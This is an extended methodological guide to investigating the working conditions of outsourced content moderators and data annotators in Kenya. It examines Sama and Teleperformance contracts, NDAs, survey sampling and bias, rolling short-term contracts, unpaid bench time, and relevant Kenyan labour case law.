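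Sama's initial contracts were for one year. One worker then had two one-year renewals, a one-week renewal and a three-month extension. The study attributes this history to W3, but elsewhere lists W3 as a Teleperformance employee, so the history probably belongs to W4 or W5. The one-week renewal may have been as terrible as it sounds, but it could also have covered a gap while Sama waited for a client's decision. Emails from that week would be the best evidence of what happened.

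Both companies could also move people to another workplace. Teleperformance's contracts allowed moves to any place that management designated "from time to time", and Sama's allowed moves to places "in or outside Kenya". Workers told the researchers that they had sometimes arrived at one office and been sent to another. Sama's contracts added that a move would not adversely affect the employee's other terms. Tighanimine and colleagues read this as a way to avoid compensating people for the disruption. It could equally be a promise that pay and status would stay the same, which a worker who lost money through a move could use against the company. An investigator should ask how much notice people received and who paid for the extra travel.

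### Pay and bonus

Sama paid W4 and W5 each 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month plus an allowance of 20,000. W5's contract included these figures, but W4's only written promise of them was the offer letter. Teleperformance offered W1 30,000 shillings, or about $230, and W3 36,000, both including the housing allowance.

Both companies also offered a bonus of up to 20% of gross monthly salary for the "achievement of set targets", but the contracts did not specify the targets. For W1 the bonus would have been up to 6,000 shillings a month. Leaving targets out of a contract is normal when they change with each project, but if the firm doesn't disclose the target or the worker's score, nobody outside management can tell whether it was right to withhold a bonus.

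Some workers told the researchers that they had met their targets and never received a bonus. Checking this would require each month's targets, the workers' scores and the payslips. W5's salary review gave a performance rating of 0 alongside a raise of 1,400 shillings. In their policy report, Pidoux and colleagues suggest that someone may have manipulated the rating. It is at least as likely that the software filled a blank field with a zero, and a general pay rise would explain the raise.

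### The non-disclosure agreement

Only the two Sama workers recovered an NDA. It was titled "mutual", meaning that the company and the worker both promised to keep secrets, but such a promise is far more useful to a company than to a moderator. Tighanimine and colleagues focus on three of its 17 clauses.

Clause 1 defined confidential information to include ordinary business secrets, information about employees and anything related to the company's operations. Read literally, this would stop a moderator from telling a union organiser how long the shifts were or how many posts each person had to review. Sama had good reasons to want some secrecy, because its workers saw users' private material and clients' unpublished rules, which nobody should be free to post online. But a clause could protect that information without covering working hours.

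Clause 6 kept these duties in force for five years after the job ended, although the job began with a one-year contract. Someone who left in March 2023 would have to stay silent until March 2028.

Clause 7 entitled the company to seek an injunction against the worker as well as money. A company that sues for damages generally has to show what the disclosure cost it, and a moderator's description of a bad roster may have cost it very little. An injunction can stop the worker from speaking in the first place, and anyone who disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court. A judge could refuse to grant it, but a worker who earns 60,000 shillings a month can hardly afford to go to court, so the threat alone may keep them silent.

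The harm the agreement does depends partly on its exceptions. An investigator should check whether it lets workers report a crime or talk to a lawyer, doctor, union or labour inspector. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce secrecy in at least some of these situations, but a worker may not know that. The study does not mention any such exceptions in Sama's NDA.

It also matters whether Sama has ever used the NDA against workers. All five workers have spoken publicly about their jobs, and the study mentions no lawsuit against them over this. Sama may not have wanted to sue people journalists were already writing about. Less prominent workers may have received warnings that never became public, so it is worth asking them for letters or messages that cite the NDA. The survey's figures on fear don't show whether Sama used the NDA, because people may have been more afraid of losing their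 next contract than of being sued.

Managers can also silence workers without a contract clause. According to ZAM, one Teleperformance employee told openDemocracy that management discouraged moderators from "discussing the nature" of their work with the company's counsellors. The company rejected the workers' claims about its counselling. If the account is accurate, this was worse than most NDAs because it made the counselling nearly useless.

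The two NDAs also named different companies, Samasource Kenya Limited and Samasource Kenya Private Limited, although both people worked at the same site. Former workers should therefore check which company they signed with before making a claim. Obtaining an NDA or contract through an access request does not cancel the duty of confidentiality, so workers should get legal advice before publishing either.

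### How typical the documents are, and what Sama has changed

The analysis depends on three contracts and one appointment letter from union activists who believe that their employers ended their contracts in retaliation. Their known dates of employment at the two firms end by 2023. This selection probably matters less for the contracts' wording than it would for a survey of opinions, because companies rarely write special contracts for workers who later become activists. The Teleperformance contracts that openDemocracy reviewed separately had the same 45 to 48 hours a week in a "24/7 environment", which suggests a standard template. The selection matters more for the workers' accounts of how managers used the clauses.

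The study also lists both Sama workers under Nigeria, but their agreements were with Kenyan companies, and their files contained Kenyan work permits and other immigration papers. "Nigeria" probably refers to where they came from or lived when they made the requests. The documents are therefore evidence of working conditions in Kenya rather than Nigeria.

Sama has since changed its templates. Fairwork (2025) reports that the company removed the wording that allowed work beyond standard hours without extra pay. It also deleted a clause that allowed trainee contracts to be extended verbally, so extensions now have to be in writing. Contracts for casual workers now specify which country's law governs them, and trainees no longer have to pay for business travel beyond their daily commute. Sama revised the form on which workers consent to the collection of their data, which had implied that refusing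 might affect their employment.

These are real improvements, and the most important is the deletion of the overtime wording. Sama said that it already paid for overtime and that the template was out of date, but workers told Fairwork that time spent in meetings and correcting rejected work could go unpaid. Fairwork interviewed 32 workers, but Sama did not give it access to company sites or approve a company-wide survey. The new template also doesn't show that existing staff received new contracts. Fairwork's list of changes does not include the NDA, so people who signed it should assume that it still applies.

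### A checklist for reading the contract

CIPIT's *AI and the African Gig Economy*, from a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, includes a checklist that recommends explicit overtime terms, limits on hours and support during busy periods. Archer (2026), in *How tech workers can spot deceptive recruitment in Kenya*, advises workers to save job offers, recruitment messages and payslips along with the contract. For outsourced data work, it is worth checking the following:

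- **Documents:** Are all pages, attachments and extensions there, and do they name the same employer?
- **Job:** Would a stranger know from the title and duties that the work includes moderation or graphic material?
- **Hours:** Who can add hours or change shifts, with how much notice, and at what rate of pay?
- **End date:** When does the contract end, and who decides on renewal?
- **Pay:** Are the salary, allowances and bonus targets in writing, and do the payslips match them?
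- **Place:** Who pays if the employer moves the job?
- **Secrecy:** What does the NDA cover, how long does it last, and whom may the worker still talk to?
- **Practice:** Which dated record would show how the employer used each clause?

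## Surveying workers and judging the sample

A contract shows what an employer may demand, but an investigator has to ask workers how often the employer demands it. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* reports that most research on data work has relied on interviews and surveys. Anyone running or judging such a survey has to consider whom to count, how to reach and protect them, and what to ask.

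### Whom to count

Pollsters prefer to start from a list of everyone in the group, such as an electoral roll, and draw names at random. Pidoux and colleagues know of no public list of data workers in Africa. Outsourcing firms have staff lists, but these may leave out workers who are between projects.

Platform workers are easier to find because researchers can post a questionnaire as a task. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) used this method on Microworkers and Clickworker and got 639 complete responses to a 133-question survey. An annotator in a Nairobi office would not see such a task unless they also worked on the platform, so large platform surveys are a poor guide to conditions in outsourcing firms.

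Without a list of workers, it helps to define the group narrowly, for example as everyone who annotated or moderated at one firm's Nairobi sites in the past 12 months. The definition should be based on tasks, since job titles can mislead, and should include workers on the bench. Whether to include former workers is harder to decide. They can speak more freely, and leaving them out would miss the people whom the job drove away, but they may describe conditions that have since changed. It is probably best to include them, ask when they left and report their answers separately.

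### Reaching workers through an employer, a union or an open call

The easiest way to get a random sample is through the employer. The employer can also tell researchers how many people received the questionnaire, which they need to calculate a response rate. The main drawback is that a worker whose contract is up for renewal may doubt that a survey sent by the company is anonymous.

The employer can also refuse, as Sama did when Fairwork asked for site visits and a company-wide survey for its 2025 assessment. The refusal doesn't prove that Sama had something to hide, since a client may restrict who enters the building. But such a restriction would not have prevented an online survey, which was Sama's best chance to show that complaints were rare.

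Fairwork instead recruited through scholars, policymakers, unions and worker organisations, and through a public call on social media. Several dozen people came forward, and the researchers selected 32, giving priority to current workers and those who had left within the past year. They paid participants more than the local living wage for interviews of about an hour. Payment probably improved the sample, because it gave people without a grievance a reason to take part. Fairwork was trying to understand how Sama managed its workers and did not aim for a representative sample. The 32 were equivalent to about 1% of Sama's workforce in Kenya and Uganda.

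A union can reach people who would ignore a message from a stranger. The African Content Moderators Union sent Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire to its network, and respondents were not paid. WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, worked with Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which has about 1,100 members, for *Life After Meta* (2026). It reached workers through the association's channels, according to its *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*. The disadvantage is that people in contact with a union are more likely to have complaints. They may also know more about their rights, and so recognise a compulsory meeting after hours as unpaid overtime when a colleague would not.

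Open calls reach workers beyond a union's contacts. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity tested their questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, also draws on interviews with 15 of the respondents. With an open call, researchers don't know how many people saw it and ignored it, and they may struggle to tell whether a respondent does the job or has answered twice.

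Researchers can find current staff without the employer's help. For *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a US team used targeted emails, social media posts and flyers to recruit 19 content moderators and 26 people in technical support or data labelling, all of whom said they currently held those jobs. The sample is tiny, but it has a comparison group, which most studies of data work lack.

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers are the researchers. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, explain how 25 workers chose their own questions, received training and investigated their workplaces with colleagues. The project paid them €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours of work. One of the 25, the former moderator Botlhokwa Ranta, interviewed women who had worked at Sama about gender-based violence and their dependence on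 work visas. The women might well have told a visiting academic much less. But the project accepted only workers who were already involved in organising. This made sense for safety, because they had the experience and contacts to handle the risks, but it also makes the participants unusual among data workers.

### How the main studies compare

Equidem interviewed workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. The table's dates and client numbers for this study come from *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, Altiorem's summary of Equidem's report.

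| Study | Period | Size | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pidoux and colleagues | Project ran August 2024 to March 2025 | 81 survey responses | 96% were content moderators and 83% were unemployed; of those who answered, 94% were in Kenya and 71% had worked at Sama |
| WageIndicator | Around the 2026 layoffs at Sama | 57 survey responses | Kenyan workers from platforms and outsourcing firms, aged about 27 on average |
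| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | April to July 2025 | 160 survey responses, 15 interviews | US workers at 28 companies; 45% were part-time employees |
| Equidem | August to October 2024 | 113 interviews | 42 worked for suppliers of Meta, 24 of ByteDance and 17 of OpenAI |
| Fairwork | 2024 to 2025 | 32 interviews | Mainly current and recent Sama workers |
| Data Workers' Inquiry | 2023 to 2025 | 25 worker-researchers, 21 works | Organisers from platforms and outsourcing firms in several regions |

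Pidoux and colleagues' sample reflects an earlier period than its date suggests. Sama had stopped doing content moderation more than a year before the project began. Only three of the 81 respondents worked exclusively as labellers, so nearly all of those who had been at Sama must have been moderators, most likely in a department that no longer existed. Their answers are useful evidence about that department but of little use for judging annotation at Sama in 2025.

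The American and WageIndicator samples both mix workers from outsourcing firms with workers from platforms, so an average across either sample may not describe either group well. The employers listed in the American survey include the platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another, perhaps because they counted different sets of respondents.

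Accounts of Equidem's survey give different figures. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes a survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya who reported 60 incidents of psychological harm. In IHRB's commentary, one of Equidem's own investigators gives the full 113 interviews but leaves out Ghana. The 76 may exclude workers in the Philippines. It is safer to check any percentage against Equidem's report before quoting it, and the 60 incidents do not necessarily represent 60 people.

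### Protecting the people who answer

Anonymity helps protect workers from retaliation, and both Kenyan surveys in the table offered it. But it prevents researchers from asking follow-up questions, comparing an answer with a payslip or reliably spotting duplicates. In a confidential survey, the researchers know who took part but store the names separately and never publish them. They can check answers more thoroughly, but workers have to trust them more, and a court might order the researchers to hand over the names.

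Survey respondents can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. Pidoux and colleagues had two respondents in Uganda and two in Ethiopia, and a manager might recognise one of them from their country, employer and job title. Researchers can reduce this risk by merging small groups before publishing. Three moderators at Telus in Germany who made a podcast for the Data Workers' Inquiry used pseudonyms, distorted their voices and spoke German so that their accents in English would not identify them. Lawyers reviewed the podcast before its release.

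Researchers can protect workers and still describe their sample. AlgorithmWatch distributed its Kenyan survey through encrypted Telegram and WhatsApp groups, which was a reasonable precaution. But its article doesn't give the number of respondents, so readers can't tell whether a complaint came from a few workers or hundreds.

### Optional questions and answer categories

Pidoux and colleagues made every question optional because of the risk of retaliation. This probably kept some frightened people from abandoning the questionnaire, but it also meant that the number of answers varied by question. Of the 81 respondents, 68 named an employer, 63 gave a contract length, 58 answered the question about salary and 55 the one about renewals. Comparing two of these results may therefore mean comparing different people. The researchers recommend making the core questions compulsory and leaving the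 sensitive ones optional. A "prefer not to say" option would let people decline while showing that they had read the question.

Answer categories can be too broad or overlap. The longest working day respondents could choose was "more than 8 hours", which grouped eight and a half hours with fourteen. This category also doesn't reliably indicate overtime in Kenya, because someone with a 45-hour contract spread over five days works nine hours a day without any overtime. Contract lengths were given in ranges such as 3–6 and 6–12 months, so a person with a six-month contract could have chosen either.

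Pay questions work better with ranges, since many people who would not reveal an exact salary will tick a bracket. Union members helped adjust the brackets to local pay. For hours, it is better to ask when the person started and finished work on each day of their last full working week, and how long their breaks were. This takes longer to answer, but people can remember a specific recent day better than they can estimate a typical one.

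### What 38 out of 62 can tell us

In Pidoux and colleagues' survey, 62 people answered the question about actual working hours, and 38 of them (61%) said they worked more than eight hours a day. Suppose for a moment that these 62 were a random sample from a large workforce. The standard error measures how much the percentage would vary from one such sample to another. For a share *p* and *n* answers, it is

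√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.613 × 0.387 / 62) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points either way, so the 95% interval is 49% to 73%. The score interval, which works better for small samples, is 49% to 72%. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. So even with perfect sampling, 62 answers are not quite enough to rule out that slightly fewer than half of the workers exceeded eight hours.

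The real uncertainty is larger because these 62 people were not a random sample. No study in the table used one. The formula accounts only for chance variation in who is sampled, and assumes that people with long hours were as likely to answer as everyone else. The same 61% could have come from a true share of 44% if they were twice as likely to answer, or 76% if they were half as likely, and both figures lie outside the interval.

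A bigger sample of the same kind would not solve this. With 6,200 answers, the margin of error would shrink to about one point, but the estimate could still be 15 points off.

The 19 people who skipped the question add to the uncertainty. If none of them worked more than eight hours, the share among all 81 respondents would be 47%, and if all of them did, it would be 70%. This range does not depend on random sampling, but it describes only the 81 respondents, not the workforce.

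### Which way the bias may run

People with bad experiences have more reason to answer a survey run with a union, and some of Pidoux and colleagues' respondents may also be claimants in the lawsuits against Meta and Sama. This doesn't make their answers false, but it is a reason to ask for supporting documents.

Other biases instead lead surveys to understate problems. Someone who works twelve hours a day has little time for a questionnaire, and a migrant without valid papers may avoid anything that looks official. A survey of current staff misses those who left because they could no longer cope, so it may understate psychological harm. Surveys conducted through the employer probably understate problems the most, because the workers with the most to fear have the strongest reason to give safe answers.

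Former workers may remember the worst weeks most clearly, or they may have forgotten how tired they were. Pidoux and colleagues suggest that their reliance on former workers matters less in a trade with such high turnover. This is partly right, since many people leave just because a contract ends, but what former workers report may still be out of date.

WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association ran their survey when layoffs were at their peak, which almost certainly raised the share of respondents worried about the future. The timing should have had less effect on answers about the previous month's earnings, unless work had already begun to decline.

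These biases don't necessarily cancel out, and nobody knows their size. For complaints such as low pay, the union samples are more likely to overstate than understate how common the problem is. The direction of the bias is less clear for long hours.

### What a non-random sample can still prove

A small sample can show that a practice exists. If a company claims that it never requires unpaid work, one worker's roster and payslip for the same period can disprove it. If several workers at different sites describe the same practice, it is hard to blame one supervisor.

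Small samples are also good at finding common problems. If a practice affects one worker in ten, the chance that none of 32 randomly chosen workers would have experienced it is 0.9³², or about 3%. Fairwork's 32 workers were not chosen randomly, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a few dozen careful interviews can uncover most widespread practices, though they can't show whether a practice affects 10% of staff or 60%.

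Comparisons within a sample can be informative if the same bias affects both groups. In Pidoux and colleagues' survey, long hours were more common among Sama workers than Majorel workers. But only ten Majorel workers gave their contracted hours, and respondents could name several employers, so the difference needs further investigation before it can be treated as a finding.

The Kenyan studies share contributors and recruiters, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it first appears. Mophat Okinyi, a former Sama worker, co-authored Pidoux and colleagues' survey, helped Fairwork recruit participants and wrote one of the pieces for the Data Workers' Inquiry. He also co-authored *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya. The Data Labelers Association helped both Fairwork and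 WageIndicator find workers. This overlap is not improper, since few people have the trust and contacts needed for this research. But the same worker may appear in several studies, so adding their samples together could count people twice. The American survey is more independent, though a union ran it.

### How to build a better survey

The best survey design needs the employer's cooperation but keeps the employer away from the answers. The firm would give a university its full staff list, including people waiting between projects and those who left in the past year. The university would draw names at random, contact people on their personal phones and never tell the firm who had replied. For a workforce of 3,000, about 340 answers would give a margin of error of five percentage points. A high response rate matters more than a large total, since 340 replies from 400 invitations are far more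 trustworthy than 340 from 3,000. A client such as Meta could, and probably should, make this kind of survey a condition of its contracts.

If the firm refuses, researchers can recruit workers near the office. Of the 67 people who told Pidoux and colleagues where they worked, 37 worked only on site. Researchers could choose shifts at random and hand out cards with a survey link at nearby bus stops, out of sight of the guards. This would reach people who have never heard of the union, but it would miss home workers and those on the bench between projects.

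Another option is respondent-driven sampling, in which each participant passes a few coded invitations to colleagues. Researchers ask how many colleagues each person knows and give less weight to those with many contacts, who are more likely to receive an invitation. The method works only if the workers' networks connect and people report their number of contacts fairly accurately. Paying for referrals speeds up recruitment but attracts impostors. The codes must not reveal who invited whom.

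Researchers should ask each respondent how they heard about the survey. If workers recruited through a union report similar hours to those recruited at a bus stop, bias from the union's network is probably small. If their answers differ widely, researchers should publish both results instead of an average. A comparison group would also help, ideally call centre staff at the same firm, who may have the same contracts and managers but do different work.

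Researchers should also ask some participants for payslips, contracts and rosters, and return to the same people after three or six months. Some contracts will have ended by then, so the researchers can record who was renewed, who is waiting for a new project and who has left, without relying on memory.

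## Measuring contract length, renewal and unpaid waiting

A data worker can spend three years in the same job on contracts of a few months each. To judge how secure the job was, an investigator needs the dates of every contract, the gaps between them and how much warning the worker had before each one ended. A timeline is the simplest way to bring these together.

### Building the timeline

Each contract, extension and gap gets its own row. For a contract, the investigator records:

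- the start and end dates and the employer's full legal name
- the date the worker signed
- the date the worker learned whether another contract would follow
- the notice that either side had to give to end it early

The row for a gap should show whether anyone promised to call the worker back, whether the firm paid anything and how the wait ended.

The signing date is easy to overlook. Someone who signs a contract on 10 March that is dated 1 March has worked nine days without written terms and is in a poor position to bargain over them. The date of the renewal decision may matter even more. Two people on identical three-month contracts are in different situations if one hears about renewal a month before the contract ends and the other hears on the last afternoon.

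Few people accurately remember when their contracts started and ended, so contracts, payslips, and bank or mobile money statements are better sources for these dates. Kenyan workers can also ask the National Social Security Fund, the state pension scheme, for a record of their monthly contributions. A missing month suggests a gap between contracts, although the employer may have failed to pay in.

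Notice periods show how much of a contract the worker could count on. Under Kenya's *Employment Act* (2007), an employer who pays monthly can end most contracts with 28 days' written notice, unless the contract sets a longer period. A one-year contract therefore doesn't guarantee a year's wages. It still protects the worker much more than twelve one-month contracts, because an employer has to prove a fair reason for dismissing someone early but generally not for letting a contract run out.

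### Why one figure misleads

The Sama moderator with the one-week renewal in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* had five contracts over about 39 months. The first three were for a year each, the fourth was for a week and the last was for three months. The mean length is just under eight months and the median is a year. If asked in a survey "How long is your contract?", this moderator could have answered a year, a week or three months, depending on the date. Only the full sequence shows that the job was fairly steady for three years and then became very insecure.

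Company statistics can also mislead because the share of short contracts depends on whether the company counts staff on a given day or contracts signed over a year. Suppose a firm fills 100 posts with one-year contracts and another 100 with one-month contracts that it keeps renewing. On any given day, half the staff have a one-year contract. Over the year, the firm signs 100 one-year contracts and 1,200 one-month contracts, so 92% of its contracts last a month. A company defending itself would probably quote the first figure and a union the second. An investigator should ask for both, along with the number of people who had at least one gap between contracts.

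Length of service is a separate measure again. The average stay of 25 months at Sama is compatible with two contracts or with twenty-five.

### What the 2026 questionnaire found

Pidoux and colleagues asked about contract length and renewals separately. Of the 63 people who answered the question about length, 15 had contracts of less than three months, 5 of three to six months, 22 of six to twelve months and 14 of more than twelve months, while 7 had no contract. The results have no separate category for permanent jobs, so some of the 14 may have been permanent employees.

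Of the 55 people who answered the question about renewals, 20 had been renewed three or more times, 4 twice and 14 once. Another 13 had never been renewed, and 4 didn't know. These numbers are hard to interpret without start dates. Someone renewed three times could have been in the job for four months or four years, and someone never renewed may have been dismissed, may have left by choice or may still have been on a first contract.

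Very short, repeatedly renewed contracts seem to have been more common at Sama than elsewhere, though the difference is smaller than the raw counts suggest. Sama accounted for 14 of the 15 shortest contracts and 18 of the 20 that were renewed most often, but 48 of the 68 people who named an employer had worked there. If all the firms had behaved alike, about 11 of the 15 and 14 of the 20 would have come from Sama. Pidoux and colleagues also describe non-renewal as concentrated at Sama, with 10 of 13 cases, but that is hardly more than its share of the sample.

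*Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) supports the finding about very short contracts. Based on 46 interviews and visits to three of Sama's delivery centres, it reports that a significant proportion of workers had one-month or three-month contracts, and that some had been on them for years. Sama helped to recruit some of the interviewees and the researchers found others without its knowledge, so the finding doesn't depend only on people in contact with a union. Sama's senior managers did not dispute it, but said they had been unaware of how widespread one-month contracts had become.

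### Life on the bench

Workers on the bench at Sama received neither wages nor benefits. Fairwork reports that one worker interviewed in 2023 called being on the bench "a sort of workplace purgatory". Michael, an annotator whose name Fairwork changed, had been at Sama since 2021 and found his periods on the bench particularly stressful.

Testimony AlgorithmWatch published in June 2026 suggests the wait can be long. Lilian, a former moderator at a large American-owned outsourcing firm in Nairobi, described repeated waits of several months, during which she struggled to pay for rent and food. Vivian, who had worked there for over a year, went on the bench and never heard from the firm again. The article uses pseudonyms and doesn't identify the employer, so these accounts can't be counted as further evidence about Sama.

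The two sources also define the bench differently. Fairwork describes a gap between contracts, whereas AlgorithmWatch describes an unpaid suspension in which the worker remains on call. If the contract has ended, the firm usually owes nothing for the wait, but it also has no right to the worker's time. If the contract is still running, the worker may have a claim for wages, which could be large. The end date on the last contract and any message announcing the bench should show whether the contract had ended.

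Nobody seems to have measured how many data workers wait unpaid between contracts, or for how long. Asking returning workers how long they waited would give too low an average, because it would leave out people who had not returned, such as Vivian. A better method is to take everyone whose contract ended in a given month and record how many were back after one, three and six months. Those who found another job in the meantime need to be counted separately, since they may have been glad to leave.

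Leaving out time on the bench also makes monthly pay look higher than it is. Suppose an annotator has six three-month contracts in two years, with an unpaid month on the bench after each. The salary is 30,805 shillings a month, about $238, which was Sama's minimum in Kenya from August 2025. The annotator earns 554,490 shillings over 18 paid months, which averages 23,104 shillings a month over the full 24 months, a quarter less than the monthly salary. A questionnaire that asked only for monthly salary would record the higher figure. Any earnings from other work during the gaps should go into the timeline separately, because they show how the worker got by while waiting rather than what the annotation job paid.

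### What workers lose at each break

Several rights under Kenya's Employment Act depend on how long a person has worked without interruption.

| Right | Legal minimum | Effect of short or broken service |
|---|---|---|
| Annual leave | 21 working days a year, or 1.75 days per month for those who leave after at least two consecutive months | A single one-month contract may earn no leave |
| Sick leave | Seven days on full pay and seven on half pay each year, after two consecutive months | The two months may start again after a gap |
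| Maternity leave | Three months on full pay, then a return to the same or a similar job | The contract may end before or during the leave |
| Severance | 15 days' pay for each completed year, on redundancy | Nothing is due when a contract simply expires, and broken service may never reach a full year |

These losses are not certain, because a court may treat a series of contracts as continuous. They also depend heavily on the length of each contract. The hypothetical annotator would earn 31.5 days of leave over six contracts, as much as someone who worked the same 18 months without a break. But the annotator might never complete a year of continuous service, and so might get no severance if later made redundant. With one-month contracts and a gap after each, the annotator could lose the leave too.

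The loss of maternity pay is probably the cruellest consequence. Sama offered three months of paid maternity leave, but workers told Cant and colleagues of pregnant women who lost their jobs or went on the bench shortly before their due date, which made them ineligible. Cant and colleagues don't say how many women this happened to. An investigator could check whether pregnancy affected renewal by comparing the renewal rate of women who had reported a pregnancy with that of other women on the same projects. Sama responded by creating a way for workers to report a pregnancy without telling their line manager. This was sensible, since a manager who doesn't know about a pregnancy can't hold it against the worker, but few workers can keep a pregnancy secret until their leave begins.

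Sama later revised its policy so that workers returning from the bench had sick leave immediately if they had previously completed two consecutive months in Kenya or one month in Uganda. Fairwork found that workers on casual contracts did not get the paid leave and private health insurance that Sama gave its fixed-term staff. Workers on the bench received no benefits either, so a break could leave them without health cover.

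### Renewal as a means of discipline

In Kenya, employers must explain the reason and hear the worker's reply before dismissing someone for poor performance or misconduct. They can usually avoid this by waiting for a fixed-term contract to end, which takes at most a month when contracts last one month.

Workers at Sama who were behind on their targets knew they had to catch up before their contract ended or they would be high on the list for non-renewal, Cant and colleagues report. Managers could also get rid of someone they disliked by letting the contract expire. In the later interviews, Fairwork heard that fear of the bench made people work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. One of the former moderators behind *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* said that raising concerns carried no weight and risked termination. Workers at the moderator's workplace often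 had to train new colleagues, and took this as a sign of how easily the company could replace them.

Of 63 questionnaire respondents, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up and 47 reported sudden contract termination as a problem. This doesn't show that short contracts caused the fear. About 79% of Sama workers feared reprisals, as did 73% of those at Majorel, where contracts of six to twelve months were more typical. There were too few Majorel workers to draw conclusions from the difference. Still, the similar figures suggest that a somewhat longer contract may not make workers much more confident if its renewal is just as uncertain. Many of these workers had also seen colleagues lose their jobs after organising, which would frighten people on any contract.

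A firm's own records could show whether complaints affect renewals. Suppose it renewed 90 of 100 workers who had never filed a grievance but only 12 of 20 who had, and the two groups had similar scores on the same project. The firm would then need to explain the difference. A firm where everyone was too afraid to complain would still pass this test, so it also helps to look at when workers complain. If grievances are rare in the last weeks of a contract and more common just after a renewal, fear of losing the next contract is a likely reason.

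Sama promised Fairwork that it would keep workers' grievance history out of renewal decisions and share anonymised complaint figures with its staff. These were good ideas, but the company was still implementing them in October 2025 and began winding down about a year later, so nobody is likely to find out whether they worked.

### Kenyan law on repeated contracts

Kenyan law allows fixed-term contracts and does not generally make a worker permanent after a set number of renewals. According to DLA Piper Africa's *Fixed-term contracts shocker*, the Court of Appeal held in 2023 that workers have no right to expect renewal unless they can point to evidence for it, and that employers need not give reasons for refusing. The same issue arises in charities, which depend on donors much as outsourcing firms depend on clients. Clyde & Co's *Fixed-term contracts do not automatically raise legitimate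 expectation for contract renewal* (2026) discusses a claim by a procurement officer whose one-year contract on a US-funded health programme was not renewed.

The Employment Act protects casual workers, whom employers typically hire by the day. If they work continuously for the equivalent of a month, or do a job that should take three months or more, the law treats them as monthly paid staff with 28 days' notice. After two months they have the same rights as if they had never been casual. The text of this rule, in section 37, provides only for a regular monthly contract, though people sometimes read it as making workers permanent.

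Courts have recently become less tolerant of long chains of contracts. In Kenya Law's *Machungo v Stanbic Bank Kenya Limited* (2025), a vehicle finance salesman said he had worked for the bank for nine years on one-year contracts. The bank said he had at first been an independent contractor. The judge held that the yearly renewals were lawful and that no severance was due when the last contract expired. But the judge awarded him two million shillings for discrimination because the bank had given contract staff less leave and worse medical cover than permanent staff and excluded them from its pension scheme. Data workers might find a discrimination claim easier to win than a demand for permanent jobs, if their employer gives permanent staff better terms for comparable work.

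A meter reader at Kenya Power worked for over eight years on contracts of mostly three months. Odhiambo (2025), in *How repeated short-term contracts breach employees' rights*, reports that a court upheld her dismissal for alleged misconduct but found that the rolling contracts had violated her constitutional right to fair labour practices, and awarded her 450,000 shillings. The judge relied partly on rules for public bodies, which must normally offer contracts of at least a year, so a private outsourcing firm could argue that the case doesn't apply to it.

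The strongest ruling for workers came from the Court of Appeal on 24 July 2026. Embu County had employed health workers on contracts of three months to a year, in some cases for two decades. The county argued that both sides had agreed to the contracts freely and that judges could not rewrite them. Oraro's *Continuous Fixed-Term Contracts vis-a-vis Permanent Employment* (2026) reports that the court found the work permanent and continuous, and concluded that the contracts were a device to deny people their rights. Mwanaspoti's *Employers can't keep workers on temporary contracts for long, court rules* reports that the court ordered the county to give about 256 workers permanent, pensionable jobs. The judges rejected a separate claim of unequal pay because the union had not produced documents to prove it.

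An annotator with several years of rolling contracts could cite the Embu ruling, since labelling data is the core, year-round business of a firm like Sama. The outcome would still be uncertain. The firm could argue that each project was temporary, whereas a county always needs nurses. Gaps between projects would make the service look less continuous, and the judges were particularly severe on Embu because it was a public employer. An annotator with two years of service also has a weaker claim than a health worker with twenty. The timeline would be central evidence, especially if it showed the same person doing the same task for the same client before and after each gap.

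Someone dismissed in the middle of a six-month contract can sue for unfair termination. The Court of Appeal has declared section 45(3) of the Employment Act, which reserved these complaints for people with at least 13 months of continuous service, unconstitutional, as CMS's *Court of Appeal declares Section 45(3) of the Employment Act,2007 Unconstitutional* (2025) reports. Workers who read the Act themselves may still come across the section.

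The Philippines, another large outsourcing centre, regulates unpaid waiting more directly. An employer that temporarily runs out of work can put staff on "floating status", generally without pay. Under article 301 of the Labor Code, a genuine suspension of up to six months does not end the employment, and workers who return keep their seniority. If the employer neither recalls them nor lawfully ends their jobs within six months, the courts generally treat them as dismissed, and they can bring a claim. Six months without wages is still far too long for most families, though Filipino workers on floating status at least have an employer and a deadline, unlike Kenyan workers between contracts.

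### Whether contracts have to follow projects

Outsourcing firms have a reasonable argument for short contracts, because clients can leave at short notice. A firm that kept paying idle staff might go bankrupt, and then everyone there would lose their jobs. Some workers may also prefer a short contract to no contract.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because Kenyan law lets a firm make permanent employees redundant when the work runs out. For a worker on 30,805 shillings a month with two completed years of service, this costs at least a month's pay in place of notice and 30 days' pay in severance, or about 61,600 shillings. That is roughly 8% of wages over the two years. The cost is closer to 4% if the firm gives notice in time and has useful work for the employee during the notice period. A firm could reasonably include this cost in its price to the client.

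But an employer making workers redundant must also notify a labour officer, consider seniority and ability when choosing whom to dismiss, and may have to defend its decision in court. After a judge ordered Sama to halt redundancies in 2023, other firms had some reason to fear that the process could take years. This risk probably discourages permanent contracts more than severance pay does.

None of this explains one-month contracts. If Sama's senior managers were unaware of how common the practice had become, they had never decided that clients' projects required it, and more junior managers may have liked the control it gave them. If the senior managers did know, they ended it fairly quickly, which suggests the business didn't need it.

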